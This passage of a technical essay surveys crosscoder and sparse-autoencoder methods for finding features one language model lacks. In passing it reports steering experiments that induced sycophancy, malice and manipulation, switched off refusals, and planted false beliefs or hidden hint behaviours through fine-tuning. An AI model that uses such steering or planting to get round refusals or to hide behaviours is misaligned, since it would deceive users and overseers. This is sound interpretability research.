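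For these reasons, the physics model should be included in the dictionary's training from the start, with latents reserved for each model. A frozen dictionary is still useful as a second test, because its failures are more informative than its successes. Training strongly pushes the physics model's encoder to activate the apology latent in the right places. If the encoder still fails on new apologies, although the same procedure works for G2, that is fairly good evidence that no simple apology feature is available at that layer. If it succeeds, attaching an untrained network in the same way would show whether the words alone were enough.

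## What comparisons of unrelated language models found

Jiralerspong and Bricken built their dedicated crosscoder to compare language models from different companies, and report two such comparisons. They found a few latents that control real differences in behaviour. They also found thousands of latents that were supposedly exclusive to one model, many of them for concepts that both models almost certainly represent.

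### Two pairs of chat models

The first pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The second was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own larger model. For each pair, the researchers trained a crosscoder with 131,072 latents on 100 million paired activations. They reserved 5% of the latents for each model. The Llama-Qwen crosscoder explained about 82% of the variance.

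Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, then labelled the latents. For each latent, it read the ten texts on which the latent fired most strongly and wrote a short description. It was then tested on whether it could distinguish those texts from ten random ones using only the description. A latent counted as interpretable if Claude was right at least 80% of the time. Labelling took about 500,000 queries per comparison, whereas training a crosscoder took a day on one graphics card. With four models to compare, labelling would probably cost far more than training the crosscoders.

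### Translating a sycophancy direction

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked that the shared latents corresponded before looking for differences. They used an existing method that doesn't involve a dictionary to find a direction for sycophancy in Llama's activations. They could then steer Llama by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations as it generated text.

To translate this direction, vA, into Qwen, they took the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged those latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity:

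vB = Σ wᵢdBᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = cos(dAᵢ, vA)

Steering Qwen with the resulting direction produced flattery and excessive agreement, much as in Llama. Directions for malice and for making up facts also transferred, although the malice direction made Llama sound nihilistic and Qwen manipulative. This is decent evidence that the shared latents match, because the researchers found the directions without using the crosscoder. However, the evidence consists of example responses, and steering Qwen with ten random shared latents would be a useful control.

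For a physics model, the similarities may matter more. The latent closest to the sycophancy direction had a cosine of only 0.38 with it, which is well above the 0.07 or so expected from the best of 131,072 random directions but far from a match. The ten latents included ones for assistant greetings, marketing copy and formal business letters. So even a large dictionary may have no single latent for sycophancy, and a physics model could lack the trait even if no latent were exclusive to the general model.

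### The exclusivity score

A reserved latent's relative norm is always 0 or 1, whether or not the other model has the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore devised an exclusivity score that doesn't rely on the crosscoder's own alignment. For a latent from model A, it works as follows:

1. Fit a linear map from A's activations to B's, using separate data.
2. Apply the map to the latent's direction.
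3. Give both models three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", and steer A with the original direction and B with the mapped one, at ten strengths.
4. Have Claude rate how similar the effects are from 1 to 5, ignoring any loss of coherence, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 1 means that the effects were nearly identical, and 5 means that they had nothing in common. The researchers scored only interpretable latents that had a recognisable effect in the model they came from, and checked 25 ratings by hand.

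The dedicated crosscoder's reserved latents received a score of 5 more often than a standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents, many of which scored 1. Even the standard crosscoder's most exclusive latents had directions in both models. The 500 weighted most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, compared with exactly 1 for a latent reserved for Llama.

A high score is still weak evidence that a feature is absent. For example, one latent made Llama talk about floating islands, but the mapped direction made Qwen repeat variations of "the user is the user", so the latent scored 5. Qwen surely has some representation of islands, so the map more likely failed for this direction, as linear maps between model families often do.

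The formula for step 2 may partly cause the problem, because it adds the map's constant vector to the mapped direction. A direction is a difference between activations, so the constant should cancel out. If the code follows the formula, every latent steers the second model partly in the same direction. In three of the five examples in the paper, the steered Qwen's output keeps returning to "the user", although strong steering in any meaningless direction might have the same effect.

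A random sample of latents that scored 5 also casts doubt on whether these features are really absent from the other model. Llama's included latents for hiking trails, severe winter weather, and travel advice, and Qwen's included latents for leap years, installing software on Ubuntu, and dowries. Both models must have learned about all of these topics.

### From 26,000 reserved latents to eight

There were too many reserved latents to check by hand. Claude flagged those whose descriptions suggested harmful or otherwise concerning content, and the researchers then steered the most promising ones:

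| | Llama | Qwen | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved latents (approximate) | 6,550 | 6,550 | 6,550 | 6,550 |
| Still firing after training | 5,178 | 5,929 | 6,532 | 6,505 |
| Also interpretable | 4,133 | 5,129 | 5,455 | 5,376 |
| Flagged by Claude | 351 | 251 | 276 | 185 |
| Reported with a clear steering effect | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the flagged latents concerned general topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Similar latents often appeared in both models' exclusive sets, even though the two models refused requests on these topics similarly. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most exclusive latents don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend using the method only to produce candidates for testing.

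There may be more than eight real differences, because nobody steered all of the roughly 20,000 interpretable latents. The filter also selected for harm, so it would probably have excluded an apology latent. Listing what a physics model lacks would require a different filter.

The clearest finding was a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When the researchers lowered the latent, Qwen described the protests and the military's suppression of them. When they raised it, Qwen defended the government. The effect held across 30 prompts on sensitive topics. Steering Llama with the corresponding direction did almost nothing, but this would also happen if the mapping between the two models had failed. Narrower latents for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad also made Qwen repeat official positions.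 The DeepSeek model had its own party-alignment latent, but DeepSeek built that model from Qwen, so this is not an independent replication.

GPT-OSS had a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When the researchers lowered it, the model attempted the text instead of refusing, though it mostly made up the words. Raising it made the model refuse even to give a sandwich recipe, citing copyright. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political latents but not this one, so it is their best evidence that the method can find differences nobody thought to test. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post by the same two researchers, explains that they chose these four models as a good test of whether the method could detect notable differences. The method might find fewer such differences in pairs chosen for other reasons.

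The evidence for the remaining two latents is less convincing. Raising a Llama latent for American exceptionalism made the model praise the United States, even when asked to describe Italy. Lowering it had no clear effect, so Llama's ordinary answers probably don't depend on it much. A GPT-OSS latent made the model call itself ChatGPT, but reliably only at strengths that also made its text incoherent.

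### How often the same latents came back

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of latents for each model and differed only in seed, while the other two reserved 1% and 3%:

| Latent | 1% and 3% runs | 5% runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
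| Chinese lending abroad | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Several other latents turned up in only one run, including one for the origins of COVID-19 and one for Native American history.

A match in all five runs is encouraging, but only three of the runs were true repeats. A latent that appears in half of all runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of appearing in all three. The latents that counted as the same also differed somewhat. The party-alignment latent responded to Chinese human rights issues and dissent in one run, and to authoritarian governments and censorship in general in another. A stricter test, such as correlating when the latents fire, might find less agreement.

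However, in a run without a Hong Kong latent, a broader latent may cover Hong Kong. As with separate SAEs, training several crosscoders on a physics model is worthwhile, even though each one will add false positives.

### Evidence from later studies

Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of either comparison, but several later studies bear on how far to trust exclusive latents.

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, applied the dedicated design to Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning to use software tools. They trained 48 crosscoders, 36 of them with reserved latents. In one of these, amplifying a single reserved latent raised by 65 percentage points the share of prompts on which the tuned model named a correct tool. A single reserved latent can therefore capture an important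 difference between two models.

The latents reserved for the tuned model did not capture all of its tool-calling ability, however. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the base model went from never naming the right tool to naming it 6.8% of the time. Reserved latents cannot contribute to the base model's reconstructions, so the researchers concluded that shared latents had carried over some of the ability. The gain was smaller with reserved latents than without them (6.1 points against 8.9), but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). An SAE trained only on the base model would show whether reconstruction alone produces some of the gain. If shared latents are responsible, reconstructing a physics model's activations with a joint dictionary could add traces of apology that the model never had.

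*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, uses a control that Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report. A crosscoder can produce latents that look specific to one condition even when the conditions don't systematically differ. *ChronoLens* therefore trains a second, "null" crosscoder to measure how often this happens, and requires the real crosscoder to have at least twice as many specific latents as the null one.

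The ideal null for comparing two language models is a pair that differs only in seed, but no such pair is available for Llama or Qwen. An easier option is to train a crosscoder on Llama's activations and a randomly rotated copy of them. Every exclusive latent would then be a false positive, and the number of interpretable ones would be a minimum against which to compare the real results.

The training objective also affects how exclusive latents look. Ognev and colleagues measured the effective number of models that use each latent:

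N = (Σ nₘ)² / Σ nₘ²

Here nₘ is the number of tokens on which model m uses the latent. If all four models use it equally often, N is 4. If one model uses it on 1,000 tokens and the others on 10 each, N is about 1.06. The four models used most SharedSAE latents almost equally often. Use was much more one-sided in earlier designs trained on the same models. The number of exclusive latents therefore depends on the design as well as the models. In the dedicated crosscoder, the researchers choose the size of the exclusive sets before training.

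A lopsided result also doesn't prove that the training data are responsible. Chaudhari and colleagues trained their dense model and mixture of experts on the same text, yet their crosscoder assigned 3,226 latents to the dense model alone and only 910 to the mixture of experts alone. Architecture produced this imbalance of more than three to one, so finding three times as many exclusive latents in a general model as in a physics model would not be enough to show that the physics text was the cause. Chaudhari and colleagues leave interpreting these latents to future work, so some of them may not be real features.

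### Training data or post-training

Jiralerspong and Bricken write that a feature's exclusivity "refers to its specific *representation*, not necessarily the model's underlying *conceptual* capability". Anthropic's post compares such features to the French word *dépaysement*, which means the feeling of being in a foreign country. English has no single word for this feeling, but English speakers can still describe it. Similarly, Llama may represent the party's positions with a combination of other features, and a physics model without an apology latent might do the same for apologies.

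The two researchers also don't claim to know where the differences come from. Refusing copyright requests and identifying as ChatGPT probably come from post-training, the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. The party-alignment latent could come from post-training, from Chinese text in the original training data, or from both. Repeating the comparison on the base versions of Llama and Qwen would help, because post-training could not explain any latents that were still exclusive to one model. For the same reason, a physics model and a general model should be compared before either has chat training.

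More importantly, all four models learned from broad data and have largely similar abilities. None of the eight latents clearly represents a concept that the other model lacks. For example, Llama can discuss Hong Kong, and Qwen can discuss the United States. The results therefore don't test whether a crosscoder can find a concept that is missing from a real language model. So far, the dedicated design has passed such a test only on synthetic data.

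Comparing the historical model talkie with its modern twin would be a good next test, and could also expose false positives. If a crosscoder classifies latents for winter weather as exclusive to the twin, that classification is probably spurious, since people wrote plenty about winter weather before 1931.

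## Testing whether a feature is really absent

A latent reserved for the general model is only a candidate for a feature that the physics model lacks. The physics model may have the feature in a form that the dictionary missed, as Qwen presumably does for the hiking trails and winter weather that the crosscoder reserved for Llama. Such a false absence can arise in at least eight ways:

| What happened | How it shows |
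|---|---|
| The sparsity penalty shrank a weak direction to zero | The latent's firing predicts part of what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct in the other model |
| The crosscoder split one concept into two exclusive latents | The firing predicts the other model's reconstruction, and a partner latent fires on many of the same tokens |
| The models represent the concept at different times | The other model has a similar latent that fires on different tokens |
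| The other model spreads the concept over several latents | Several latents together predict the firing, but no single one does |
| The other model encodes the concept nonlinearly | A nonlinear classifier detects it in new wordings, but a linear one doesn't |
| The other model represents it at another layer | The same tests succeed at that layer |
| The text didn't bring it out | The feature appears on other text |
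| The dictionary never learned it | A classifier detects the concept, but no latent matches it |

### Shrinkage and decoupling

Minder and colleagues traced two of these problems to the crosscoder's sparsity penalty. They call them complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

Shrinkage affects features that one model represents weakly. Suppose the apology latent has strength 1 whenever it fires, and the physics model's true apology direction has length a. If the crosscoder finds the right direction but gives it length ℓ, each firing adds

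(a − ℓ)² + λℓ

to the loss. The best length is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, a direction of length 5 in the general model shrinks slightly, to 4.5, while a direction of length 0.4 in the physics model disappears. The latent then looks exclusive to the general model, although the physics model's activations still contain the feature.

Decoupling happens when the two models represent a concept on overlapping sets of tokens. Suppose both represent apology on 100 tokens, the general model alone on another 50, and the physics model alone on another 20. Ideally the crosscoder would learn a shared latent for the 100 tokens and an exclusive latent for each of the other two groups. It could also learn just two exclusive latents, one firing on the general model's 150 tokens and the other on the physics model's 120. If every strength and length is 1, the costs are:

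| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 100 × 2 + 50 + 20 = 270 | 150 + 120 = 270 |
| Number of firings | 100 + 50 + 20 = 170 | 150 + 120 = 270 |

The penalty is the same either way, so nothing stops the crosscoder from learning two exclusive apology latents and no shared one.

Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest strengths across a batch of tokens. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a short direction to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because the two-latent solution uses 270 of the limited places instead of 170.

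The researchers compared both rules on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In the crosscoder with the penalty, 3,176 latents appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling. Most of the latents that appeared exclusive in the BatchTopK crosscoder showed neither. They found the same pattern in two Llama models.

The list of exclusive latents is still incomplete with BatchTopK because it favours shared latents. To remove this preference, Minder and colleagues let each model choose its latents separately. This produced more exclusive latents, but more of them were decoupled.

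BatchTopK may also miss most rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations of width 100 from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, BatchTopK and two other types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. An SAE that kept a fixed number of latents active on every token recovered 43%. These SAEs were trained on a single set of activations and were not crosscoders, but the results are a good reason not to assume a feature is absent because no latent matches it, even when reconstruction is fairly good.

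### Latent scaling

To detect shrinkage and decoupling, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. Take a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model, with strength f(n) on token n and direction d in the chat model. The test looks for the multiple of d that best explains some vector y(n) from the base model, by choosing the number β that minimises

Σₙ |y(n) − β f(n) d|²

The solution is

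β = Σₙ f(n) (d · y(n)) / (|d|² Σₙ f(n)²)

y(n) is the base model's reconstruction error in the test for shrinkage and its reconstruction in the test for decoupling. The researchers compute the same two β values for the chat model, leaving the latent out of the reconstruction when they measure the error, and divide each of the base model's β values by the chat model's. They count a latent as truly specific to the chat model if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. The second cut-off is higher because other latents overlap with d, so even a truly specific latent explains a little of the base model's reconstruction.

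The test therefore applies the chat model's direction to the base model's activations. This is reasonable for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, since fine-tuning usually changes the directions very little. The test fails for a general model and a physics model trained separately. If their widths differ, d · y(n) is undefined. If their widths are equal, d is effectively a random direction in the physics model's space. Two random directions in 1,152 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so the ratio would be near 0.03 even if the physics model represented apology as strongly as the general model does, and the test would classify nearly every latent as truly exclusive.

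Checking some shared latents would reveal the problem, because their ratios should be close to 1 and would be close to 0 instead.

### Fitting a new direction

The repair is to stop assuming a direction and find whichever one fits the physics model best. No published study appears to have tested this on separately trained models, but it is ordinary regression. We replace βd with an unknown vector v, add a constant vector c, and minimise

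Σₙ |y(n) − c − f(n) v|²

Each coordinate of v can be fitted separately. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

v = Σₙ (f(n) − f̄)(y(n) − ȳ) / Σₙ (f(n) − f̄)²

where the bars mark averages. If the latent always fires at the same strength, f(n) v is simply the difference between the physics model's average activation when the latent fires and when it doesn't. Without the constant, β equals (d · v)/|d|², so latent scaling measures only the part of v that lies along d.

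Suppose the general model's apology direction is (3, 4) and the physics model's is (−4, 3). On four tokens, the latent's strengths are 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the physics model's activations are (0, 0), (0, 0), (−4, 3) and (−8, 6). Latent scaling gives β = 0, because the two directions are at right angles. The regression gives v = (−4, 3), which fits the activations exactly.

The strengths f(n) have to be computed from the general model alone. In a standard crosscoder, they also depend partly on the physics model, so the regression would be partly circular. The reserved latents of Jiralerspong and Bricken avoid this circularity.

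Because v has over a thousand free parameters, it will always remove some of the error on the text used to fit it. If a latent fires on 10 tokens and the physics model's activations there are pure noise, v still removes about 10% of the squared error on those tokens. On new text, the same v would increase the error by about 10%. The score should therefore be the share of error that v removes on held-out documents, measured only on tokens where the latent fires, because averaging over all tokens would hide the effect of a rare latent.

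Even a good score on new text may reflect only the presence of a word such as "sorry". Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) developed a suitable control in *Beyond Decodability*. They used regression to predict a model's activations from several groups of known features at once, then dropped one group, refit the regression, and measured how much the error on test data grew. For BERT, an older language model, dropping grammatical features increased the error even when word vectors stayed in the regression. BERT's activations therefore contain grammatical information that those word vectors don't explain.

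The equivalent test for apology is to regress the physics model's activations on word vectors alone, and then on word vectors plus f(n). The word vectors should cover the words just before the token as well as the token itself, since "sorry" may have appeared two tokens earlier. Running the same regressions on G2 and on an untrained network gives reference values for comparison. If adding f(n) removes 12% of the remaining error in G2 and 2% in the untrained network, then a reduction of 11% in P1 would mean that the feature was not really absent, while a reduction of 2% would support its absence.

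The regression can also help locate a missed feature. The physics model's activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its reconstruction error, so the v for the activation is the sum of the v for each part. If most of v comes from the error, the crosscoder failed to reconstruct the feature, perhaps because of shrinkage. If most of it comes from the reconstruction, other latents already cover the feature. Those latents' directions are in the same space as v, so they can be compared with it.

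However, averaging can make a real feature look absent. If formal apologies shift the physics model's activations by some vector u and informal ones shift them by −u, the shifts can cancel out. If the physics model responds to only a tenth of the apologies that make the latent fire, v will be short and the score will be low.

### Concepts that fire at different times

Sometimes each model has an exclusive latent for the same concept, but the two latents fire on different tokens. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of exclusive latents, one for the base model and one for the chat model, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts. These pairs may reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept, but both models have the concept.

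An informal experiment with Gemma 2 2B shows how training can produce such pairs. One copy learned to complete sentences ending in "blue" or "green" correctly. The other learned from sentences with half of the endings swapped, which linked the two colours. A crosscoder trained on the two copies learned one exclusive latent for each copy, and both latents promoted "blue" and "green". Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. Both copies represented both colours, but they differed in how often the two went together. Similarly, a physics model could easily link apology with measurement errors, while a general model links it with personal slights.

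The same researcher proposed a tied crosscoder, which gives each concept three latents. One fires for both models with strength s, one only for model A with strength a, and one only for model B with strength b:

x̂A = Σᵢ (sᵢ + aᵢ) dAᵢ

x̂B = Σᵢ (sᵢ + bᵢ) dBᵢ

Each model has one direction per concept, but the two models can use theirs at different times. The loss penalizes firing the shared latent less than firing the two model-specific ones. After training, how often each latent fires indicates how much the models differ on that concept. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, a refusal latent fired for the chat model alone about a fifth as often as it fired for both. The comparison found no concept that was completely new in the chat model.

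The design suits unrelated models because dAᵢ and dBᵢ can point in any direction. But if sᵢ never fires, nothing links aᵢ to bᵢ, and they could represent unrelated concepts. A physics model and a general model might produce many such groups. Nobody seems to have tried the design on models without a common parent.

Mirrored latents in an ordinary crosscoder are harder to find when the models are unrelated. Cosine similarity between the two models' directions is uninformative, and correlations fail because the latents fire at different times. One option is to translate the general model's apology direction with a linear map and compare the result with the physics model's exclusive latents. Another is to examine what the exclusive latents fire on and look for an apology latent in each model's set.

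### Supervised probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is an apology. It tests for a concept without a dictionary. A linear probe computes w · x + b from an activation x and classifies the sentence as an apology if the result is positive. Because the probe can combine any number of directions, it can detect a concept that the physics model spreads over several latents, or one that the dictionary never learned.

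A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict that. The random labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

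| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe was hardly better at the real task but far better at memorising. This makes nonlinearly encoded features hard to test for, because a probe flexible enough to find them may also construct the concept from the words. Hewitt and Liang made nonlinear probes more selective by shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, with almost no loss of accuracy.

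*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make a rather trivial task that doesn't look like natural language. A lookup table that remembers each word's label would solve it without any training. That is a fair criticism, and for apology it is more direct to change the wording between training and test, as with linear maps, and to put the obvious words in both classes:

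| | Apology | Not an apology |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "Sorry, we mislabelled the axis." | "The data were in a sorry state." |
| Test | "We regret the error in equation 4." | "Equation 4 contained an error." |

A probe that has only learned to spot "sorry" will fail the test. The same probe should also be trained on G2 and on an untrained network. If it reaches 90% on G2, 60% on the untrained network and 62% on P1, then P1, the physics model, adds almost nothing to what the words provide. If it reaches 85% on P1 instead, the information is present in P1.

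*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that low accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe isn't expressive enough. The result for G2 shows that the probe and the examples were good enough for at least one model, but the physics model could still encode apology in a more complicated way.

### Information the model doesn't use

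A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their main task doesn't need. If a physics model separately represents first-person statements, negative events and formal tone, a linear probe could add these together and detect most apologies, even though nothing in the model combines them.

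Shen and colleagues found that a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers still held information about speech sounds in its top layers. A probe could recognise the sounds with reasonable accuracy, even though they explained almost none of the variation in the activations.

Removing information and watching how the output changes is a better test of whether a model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with an existing probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. They ranked SAE latents by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 of the top 100 latents were on both lists. Removing latents that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing latents that ranked high only for alignment with the probe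 changed 6%, and removing random latents changed 1%. When they repeated the experiment with five seeds, the difference was smaller but in the same direction, at 10.5% against 5.9%.

One could test for an apology feature by removing the probe's direction from P1's activations and checking whether its predictions after apologies get worse than they do when a random direction is removed. If they do, the physics model uses something close to an apology feature. If they don't, the model may have another copy of the information, or it may not use the information at all.

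A successful probe refutes the claim that the physics model has no information about apology, but it doesn't refute the claim that the model uses no apology feature. Most people would probably want to know whether the model uses one.

### Behaviour, layers and seeds

A more familiar test is to check the model's behaviour. A model that has the concept of an apology should assign a higher probability to "We accept the apology" after "We regret the error in equation 4" than after "Equation 4 contained an error". This comparison works even on a base model, which may not answer questions sensibly. Both passages should be in the style of the physics text, so that unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't determine the result.

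A successful test suggests that the physics model represents some relevant difference, though the word "regret" alone might be enough to produce that result. A failed test is only weak evidence that the feature is absent. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model had answered wrongly and found that a linear probe on the last layer still recovered the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The model had the information but didn't use it. Failed steering, as in the exclusivity score, is also weak evidence of absence.

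Probes and regressions take little enough compute to run at every layer, and researchers should call a feature absent only if these tests fail at every layer. Picking the best layer inflates the score, as it does with CKA, so researchers should compare the best layer of P1 with the best layers of G2 and the untrained network. They should also repeat the tests on P2 and with dictionaries trained from other seeds. If the apology feature is missing from P1 but present in P2, the physics text didn't prevent a model from learning it.

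| Test | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| New direction fitted to the latent's firing | P1's activations shift with the latent, beyond what the words explain | no average shift, though a partial or nonlinear version may exist |
| Linear probe on new wordings | the information is present and easy to extract | no simple version at that layer, if the probe works on G2 |
| Nonlinear probe | the information is present, unless the probe constructed the concept itself | fairly good evidence of absence at that layer, if the probe works on G2 |
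| Removing the probe's direction | the model uses the information | the model doesn't use it, or has another copy |
| Behaviour | the model responds to some relevant difference | the model doesn't use the concept in this task |

No single failed test in this table proves that the feature is absent. But if all the tests fail on P1 and P2 at every layer, and the same tests succeed on G1 and G2, the result is hard to explain without a real difference between the models.

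### Planting known concepts

These tests still don't show how often the whole procedure is wrong. To measure that, someone needs a physics model that is known to have certain concepts. The best way to get one is probably to put the concepts there:

1. Choose perhaps 80 concepts that the physics text hardly mentions, such as apology, haggling and bluffing.
2. Pick 40 at random and add text about them to the physics corpus, removing the same amount of physics text.
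3. Train a new physics model from scratch with the same recipe and seed.
4. Check with behavioural tests that the new model has learned the 40 concepts, and drop any that it hasn't.
5. Compare the new model with the general model, using exactly the procedure that produced the original list of missing features.
6. Count how many of the planted concepts the procedure still calls absent.

If the new model learned all 40 concepts and the procedure marks 10 of them absent, the false-absence rate is 25%, though with only 40 concepts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. The other 40 concepts can be used to measure how often the procedure correctly reports an absence, provided that tests confirm the model lacks them.

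Both rates are needed to interpret the original list. Suppose the procedure labels as absent 80% of the concepts the model lacks and 25% of the concepts it has. If half of the concepts examined are missing, about 76% of the reported absences are correct. If only a tenth are missing, about 26% are correct. A physics model probably has rough versions of many social concepts, so the second case may be more realistic.

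The amount of added text should also vary. Some concepts could appear in 100 documents, others in 1,000 or 10,000. If the procedure finds nearly all the common concepts and hardly any of the rare ones, as the results of Korznikov and colleagues suggest it might, it is really measuring how often a concept appears in the training text.

In the closest published experiment, *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) compared ten fine-tuned models with their parents. The fine-tuning planted behaviours that included false beliefs, a secret word that the model had to hint at, and a preference passed on through lists of numbers. Their crosscoder found latents that controlled the planted behaviour across the ten models, while earlier designs didn't find latents with comparable effects. This is good evidence that known differences can expose a method's weaknesses. But their crosscoder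 learns partly from the difference between the two models' activations, xB − xA, which has no clear meaning without a common parent. Their experiment also differs from the control above because it tests whether the method finds something that one model has gained, not whether it wrongly reports something as missing.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) offers some reassurance about using artificial text. A Llama model rated many of the synthetic documents as obviously machine-written, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. But this experiment also used fine-tuning, and it tested beliefs about particular facts rather than a general concept like apology.

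Retraining is feasible for small models, but generating synthetic activations takes less compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide large sets of synthetic activations in *SynthSAEBench*, with known features, some of which occur together or form hierarchies. They describe this as a lower-bound test, since a method that fails when every feature is a direction by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. It isn't worth retraining a physics model to test dictionary designs that fail on these activations.

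Planted concepts may be easier to find than natural ones. Text written to teach apology will probably contain many clear examples in similar wording, so the model may learn a strong, separate feature for it. Anything the original physics model learned about apology from occasional corrections and acknowledgements is likely to be weaker and more mixed with other features. The measured false-absence rate is therefore probably too low. Planting some concepts only through scattered, indirect mentions would give a more realistic estimate.

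## A worked comparison of a restricted model with a general one

Nobody seems to have published a dictionary comparison between a general language model and a model trained from scratch on a single domain, though researchers have separately trained dictionaries on single-domain models and compared restricted models with broader ones. An invented example can still show how the steps fit together and how few candidates might remain at the end.

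### The nearest published attempts

Dictionaries for single-domain models are fairly common. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), researchers trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello, at layers where linear probes could read many properties of the board. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses rules to check the features of a stronger chess network against chess theory. *InterPLM* (2024) describes SAEs with 10,240 latents for a small version of ESM-2, a protein model. None of these studies matched its latents with those of a general model.

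Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, compared two specialist models, Geneformer and scGPT, each trained on about 30 million cells. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of both models and looked up each latent's strongest genes in five biological databases. About 52% of Geneformer's latents matched a known process or pathway, compared with 31% of scGPT's. These totals don't show which concepts either model lacks, because Kendiukhov didn't match individual latents between the models. Part of the gap could also come from the cells used to train the SAEs, which were a single cell line for Geneformer and immune, kidney and lung cells for scGPT.

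Many single-domain models are hard to compare with a language model because they can't take the same input. A crosscoder needs paired activations from both models on the same input, but a protein model can't process an English sentence. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) avoided this problem by writing tasks in a four-letter alphabet that both genomic and language models could process, but it compared how well the models learned from examples in a prompt, not their features. A physics model avoids the problem because it takes ordinary text as input.

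Other studies had suitable pairs of models but didn't use a dictionary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with and without viral proteins. The filtered model's rank correlation with viral test results was 0.116 lower, but the gap was no longer measurable after further training on the missing proteins. These scores measure whole models, so they don't show which features changed.

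Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models that had each learned one language from separate text. On pairs of translated sentences, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78, against 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. They also rotated an English model's activation and inserted it into a German model that was completing a sentence about a country's capital. The German model usually switched to the English model's answer. This is good evidence that models can be alike without sharing any training text. However, German and English texts both cover human behaviour such as apology and deception, so neither model was missing a whole subject that the other had learned.

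The closest comparison is in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, by Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), but its two models were not trained independently. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast time series, so the second model started from the first one's weights. They then trained crosscoders on both versions. One shared latent fired on isolated spikes in a series and on timestamped accounts of naval battles.

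Roger and colleagues also trained the same architecture from scratch on time series. A dictionary comparison needs this kind of restricted model, but they left it out of their crosscoders and compared it with the fine-tuned model in other ways, including CKA and principal component analysis. CKA was between 0.86 and 0.99 on synthetic waves. But in the layers they plotted for a sine wave, two principal components explained 72 to 73% of the variance in the model trained from scratch and only 25 to 41% in the fine-tuned one.

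A medical comparison, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), has the same limitation because its specialist model appears to be fine-tuned. It also compares attention components, which move information between tokens in a transformer, rather than dictionary latents.

### An invented comparison

The following comparison is invented, as are all its numbers except those from named studies. A team trains two general models, G1 and G2, and two physics models, P1 and P2, with the same architecture and tokenizer. The team wants to know which concepts of persons, minds and deception the physics models lack.

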